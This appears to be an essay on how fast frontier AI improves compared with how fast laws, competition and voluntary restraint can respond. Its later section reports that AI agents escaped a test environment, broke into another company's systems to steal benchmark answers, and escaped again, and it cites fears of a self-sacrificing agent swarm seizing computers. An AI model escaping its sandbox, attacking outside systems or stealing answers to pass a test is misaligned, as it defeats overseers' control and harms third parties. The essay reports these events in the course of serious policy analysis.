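A government can require a test before release only if the rule is in force by the time the developer finishes the model. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The gap is wide for frontier AI because developers release new models every few months, while legislatures often take years to pass a law.

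Starting earlier does not fully solve the problem, because of what is called Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many businesses and users depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

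Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first asked for modest laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for stricter rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, and worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting also made government action more disruptive. By the time the US government issued an order over one reported flaw in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so many people were using it that the order interrupted work around the world.

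### How fast models improve

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But release dates are a poor measure of progress, because a new name can mark a small change or a large one.

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt to measure the size of the change. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR wrote 228 tasks that a program can score automatically, and paid software engineers to attempt them against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. The average time of the successful attempts is the task's length. METR then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve:

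log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 12 hours. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled every six months or a little longer. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

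The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR had no valid human timings for 29 per cent of the tasks and used experts' estimates instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human timings could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers.

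The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. In November 2026 METR added far longer tasks and some that call for judgment. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did better than those of a year earlier, but METR rated them only "borderline above the bar".

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so each better model may help the next one arrive sooner. If so, a government that planned for a constant rate of progress would fall further behind each year.

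On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

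METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that they soon might.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's case also depends on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.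 It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

A regulator that watched only released models might have missed the acceleration in AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

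Anthropic told the public less than it told METR about how much AI had sped up its research. In August it said publicly that the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not have known from it how close the company was to a doubling.

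On 22 November, OpenAI published a second kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, partly to help developers agree on limits (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It had measured how badly the base versions of 13 models predicted a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

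AI assistance may not be the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce a sudden drop in the loss without lasting acceleration. This explanation fits the public record, and nobody can rule it out from one company's curve with only a few months of data after the bend.

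Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a bend that does not appear in two capability indexes. To explain the mismatch, METR offered the hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use long answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

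There is strong evidence that models are improving quickly, and weaker evidence that the improvement is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, around the time developers began to rely on reasoning models. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend.

### How long laws take

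The EU and California both began work on their laws before the models they now regulate existed.

| Step | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | April 2021 | February 2024 (SB 1047) |
| Veto | None | September 2024 |
| Second proposal | None | January 2025 (SB 53) |
| Final approval | May 2024 | September 2025 |
| First duties for frontier developers | August 2025 | January 2026 |
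| Fines possible for those developers | August 2026 | January 2026 |

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they had to add rules for the models behind such products. They reached a political agreement in December 2023. Developers' duties under those rules began 51 months after the proposal, and the Commission could not fine developers for another year. Between the agreement and the first duties, the time horizon of OpenAI's leading model (the length of tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take people) rose from minutes to hours.

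The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU amended the Act in 2026. Most of these rules now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. The dates for frontier developers' duties did not change.

In California, about 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the transparency rules in July 2025, after the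 experts had reported, and Newsom signed it that September. A legislature can therefore act within three months when much of the preparation is done, but SB 53 passed quickly partly because it required less of developers than SB 1047 had.

### A worked example

If a measure doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

At the current doubling time of about four months, a model's time horizon would grow by 19 per cent during a 30-day government review. Over a three-year legislative process, it would double nine times, a 512-fold increase. The table also shows results for doubling times of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025, and three months, the pace from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

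| Doubling time | 30-day review | 23 months (SB 1047 to SB 53) | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | about 200-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 4 months | 19% | about 54-fold | 512-fold |
| 7 months | 10% | about 10-fold | about 35-fold |

The 30-day column changes little with the doubling time, so a government loses little by holding a short review, however fast AI is moving. The three-year column varies more than a hundredfold, too wide a range for a legislator to plan around. The 512-fold increase may not mean much either, because multiplying 12 hours by 512 gives about three years of full-time human work, far beyond the tasks METR used to establish the trend.

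A 512-fold longer horizon does not mean 512 times the risk either. Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The measure also covers only software tasks, at a success rate of one in two. A model that fails that often would be useless to a bank that relied on it, but it might be good enough for a criminal who can try a hundred times. Risk can also rise suddenly. A gain of 19 per cent may make no difference, or it may be enough for a model to finish an attack that it previously got only halfway through.

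### What speed breaks in practice

As models improve, the tests used to measure them are the first thing to become outdated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the suite, so the estimate depended on a handful of very long tasks, often ones that no human had been timed on. Such a test can show that a model is very capable but can hardly distinguish it from one several times better. If a law sets a limit at a certain score, every new model may exceed it, leaving officials unable to tell which ones need attention.

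Writing harder tests takes time, because someone has to pay experts to do tasks that last for days. Cotra's forecast shows how little warning there can be. In January 2026 she expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too conservative.

Technical standards also arrive late. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They had not finished by that November, which was a main reason for the postponement. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Companies could reasonably complain that they had to prepare for rules they had not seen.

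Finally, evaluators get too little time with each model. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at Anthropic, about as long as the interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A thorough review can also be out of date when it appears. METR published its judgment on Anthropic's models of 15 July on 5 November, nearly four months later, or almost one doubling at the current rate. The judgment was still useful for checking Anthropic's reasoning, but it came too late to affect what the company did with those models.

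### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that comparisons like these measure the wrong thing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use the products well. AI methods may improve quickly, but the later stages depend on how fast people change their habits, companies reorganise and institutions adapt. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work to suit them. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, partly because existing regulation requires evidence first.

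If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the effects of AI will spread over decades, and governments can watch them and respond. They therefore favour making society more resilient over drastic measures against speculative risks. Slow spread would also ease part of Collingridge's dilemma, because the technology would become entrenched slowly.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. For the best models in September, the extrapolation implied that AI could do 27-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The companies' own data put the figure at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the gap shrank but was still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The comparison is imperfect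 because some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic had not released similar data, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to these limitations alone. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Other evidence suggests that adoption is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it grew fast enough to increase eightfold over a full year. Revenue is a better sign of use than a benchmark because it shows that customers are paying, but it doesn't show that they have reorganised their work. The 2026 rate also covers only a few months and may not last.

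The more important objection is that some harms do not depend on wide adoption. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if a hospital may need ten years to change how it works. AI research does not depend on outside customers either, because the developer is the first user of its own model. If METR is right about Anthropic, a company can adopt AI within months in the work that determines how soon the next model arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason for legislators to take their time over AI in hiring, schools or insurance, but a much weaker reason to take their time over cyberattacks, biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

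### Faster forms of law

A legislature can save time by passing a general law and letting officials fill in the details. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act. The Parliament and the member states then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Even this faster route takes about one doubling, not counting the time the Commission needs to write the proposal, but an amendment could take years.

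American agencies can sometimes act faster with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has answered public comments. The Commerce Department used one in November 2026 for its new limits on remote access to chips. But these rules can also be dropped quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, and the next administration dropped it four months after it was published. A company may hesitate to spend much on complying with rules that can be dropped so easily. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Congress would have to say plainly what an agency may change.

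Codes of practice are another way to avoid writing every detail into a law. The EU's code took about nine months from its first meeting to publication, and nearly 1,000 people took part. The Commission can revise it without reopening the AI Act. Companies know best which tests are practical, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also benefit from rules they already meet. They can also decline to sign, as Meta did.

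Lawmakers can also give a law an expiry date, so that they have to decide later whether to renew it. This suits restrictions that may turn out to be unnecessary. It is riskier for protections that people rely on, because a law can lapse when nobody wants it to. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats had broad support, but it expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress did not revive it until November. A frontier AI law could lapse the same way just as more dangerous models appeared.

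Regular reviews avoid that danger but often lack force. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to SB 53 each year, but the legislature can ignore them. The EU's Commission has to review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, and at the current rate METR's time horizon doubles three times between reviews. A review can instead start in response to an event. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends reviews linked to risk and capability thresholds, and several connected instruments instead of one exhaustive law. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots, proposes similar triggers and suggests that governments measure their own delays, such as the time between receiving a report and acting on it. Measuring delays would cost little and would show whether they came from missing information,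 slow decisions or a lack of staff.

Only some parts of a law need to change quickly. Most experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it within a decade. One of them objected that regulation sets out the values and expectations that new technology has to meet. A duty to report accidents, a right for inspectors to see a model and a power to stop a release can stay the same for many years, so it makes sense to put these in the law and let officials update the tests, scores and thresholds as AI changes.

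Those officials would still need current information. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards once AI doubled the speed of a company's research. In August 2026, someone with only Anthropic's public report would have concluded that the company was below that threshold, when the private version showed that it might already have crossed it.

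## Commercial competition and voluntary restraint

A developer that discovers its research is speeding up can slow down without waiting for a law. But if its competitors carry on, it may lose customers, investors and staff to them, and a less careful company may end up with the most capable model. Executives can therefore each decide to go fast even though they would all prefer a slower pace.

### A model of the race

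Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

c − s

wins, so a team can make up for weaker researchers by taking fewer precautions. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race. If µ is small, cutting corners does.

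The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

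se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution.

With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 1/2. Neither team can secure this outcome alone, because if one takes full precautions, the other does better by taking slightly fewer.

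The formulas that Armstrong and his colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when winning depends more on capability than on risk-taking (a high µ). Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

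The surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely when competitors know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. If two bitter rivals have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind, and the American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Dario Amodei wrote in November. They also know much about each other's capabilities, since they publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products.

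The model doesn't justify hiding information from a regulator, because it includes no regulator and the teams in it cannot prove to one another that they are taking precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

The model leaves out other things that matter in practice. It assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release new systems repeatedly, and a company that is second in March may lead in June. It also treats every precaution as a disadvantage, although some safety work improves the product, and a business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files by mistake.

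### Reasons for a company to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accepted that competition can push companies to spend too little on safety, but thought companies might solve this problem together. They expected companies to cooperate more readily if they trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperation, and all lose a lot when it fails. They thought it would also help if a company risks little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by being careless when others are careful.

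They also questioned how much being first is worth. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if it can catch up easily, nobody has much reason to rush. AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. No single loss would then be final, though companies would still hurry if the gaps between them were small.

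Commercial pressures can also reward care. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, scandals damage a company's reputation, and victims can sue. An insurer could charge a careful developer less. These pressures work best when buyers can judge the product and bear the harm themselves. But few customers can tell how safe a complex model is, as Askell and colleagues point out, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, as when a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians. Insurers also have trouble judging the risk, because they set premiums from past losses and there is no record of AI catastrophes to use.

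Recruitment may be a stronger pressure, because there are so few top researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by being in the lead.

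Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but objects to the bargain, in which Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race for capability in exchange for safety practices he considers far from adequate. He adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices. Amodei's evidence is also one executive's account of his own company's influence. That account is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but much less so for a delay that would make a rival lose its place in the market.

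### What developers planned to do about a careless rival

Developers foresaw that a competitor might go ahead without safeguards, and wrote clauses about it into their safety frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

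Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. The company could lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

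Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended some safeguards for the whole industry. It said these would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on whether the others did.

These clauses make sense for each company taken alone. If a criminal can already use a careless rival's model, stricter safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm. But safety also falls this way in the race model, where each team lowers its safety level because another has. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because developers still measure themselves against the most careless one.

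The clauses also weaken laws that rely on companies' own frameworks. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer that relaxes its safeguards under a competitor clause is still following its framework.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. The company deactivated and encrypted the more capable model, a research prototype, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for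 safety slowdown* (Axios) reports that it also paused training. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped again.

OpenAI stopped for a while despite the competition, but only after its own models had attacked another company, when carrying on would have been hard to defend to customers or the government. A company that slows down before anything has gone wrong would be harder for the theory to explain.

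### The calls to slow down

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from studying them.

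On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

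The signatories of the statement didn't ask any company to slow down. They referred to "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is close to what the race model predicts. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

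On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

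Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

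Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already opposed a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, which might buy fewer if development slowed. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

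In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps competitors in their current positions, even if it proposes the agreement sincerely.

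### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had moved in recent months. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable, a waiting period Amodei called an experiment.

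Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a sacrifice this is. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The METR evaluators inside the company may also be able to check.

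A real delay can still have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how AI research speeds itself up to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the delay, so they will start the January run knowing more than they would have in November.

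By the same estimates, rules on how developers use their models do more than a late start to training:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

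Amodei wants Congress to make the longer wait compulsory. The figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the forecast for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. The figures also come from people who want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any one number, because if better models accelerate research, keeping them out of research for a while slows it more directly than delaying the training of the next model.

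The six weeks may be more valuable for safety than for slowing progress. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and stolen model weights can't be recovered. The delay also shows that a leading company can hold back without an incident forcing it to, which the simplest reading of the race model would not predict. Its competitors may not follow. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

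### The antitrust obstacle

Developers could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but American law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

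The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with one another, the risk is high. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

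A pause needs commitments, notifications, checks and penalties to work, but these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Courts may also not accept safety as a defense. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to third parties. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

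On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated a slowdown, largely through their executives' public exchange on 12 September, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules.

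The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public is weak evidence of one. None of them promised that day to withhold a particular model if the others did the same. But the suit shows that public praise can be enough to draw a legal claim, which gives every developer a reason to be vague about whether it would follow a competitor's example. Anthropic's November delay was legally safer because the company acted alone, but that also limits its effect.

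Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption altogether. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as broad, whereas Amodei presented his as narrow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

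Several lawyers take a middle position. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller writes that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Much of the disagreement over antitrust law arises because people have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share test methods and accident reports already, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate against distillation, which threatens their business. A binding agreement to limit the speed of development would be legally riskier. Guidance from federal agencies would not fully protect it, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is for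 Congress to require every developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Antitrust law therefore leaves the companies dependent on the government for the restraint they say they want, but the present administration opposes such restraint.

### Whether strict rules send development abroad

Governments compete too. Opponents of regulation often argue that if one country is strict, developers will move to another. Scherer predicted this in 2016, assuming that AI work needs little equipment and can move cheaply.

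Developers of frontier models can no longer relocate easily to avoid regulation. A developer that left the United States would need to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere, the electricity to run them, and researchers willing to move. It might also need American export licences for the chips. Building its next data centre abroad would be easier than moving an existing one, so any effect of regulation on where developers operate is likely to appear slowly, through new investment.

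A company cannot avoid many of the rules by moving to another country. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, wherever it trained them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. That spring OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected, and restored it about a month later with changes. The authority had influence over an American company because the company wanted Italian customers.

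Companies more often respond to strict rules by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta kept its new Llama models that handle images as well as text out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta continued developing the models in the United States. Losing access to them was a real harm to Europeans, but a different one from losing an industry.

California is a better test of whether regulation makes developers leave, since so many of them are there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state almost a year after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence that developers stay when regulated, because the law requires little beyond transparency and its fines are small. Europe's small share of the world's computing power is also weak evidence that regulation drives them away. The United States was already far ahead before the AI Act's duties for frontier developers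 began in August 2025, and energy prices, investment and the location of the big cloud companies could all explain the gap.

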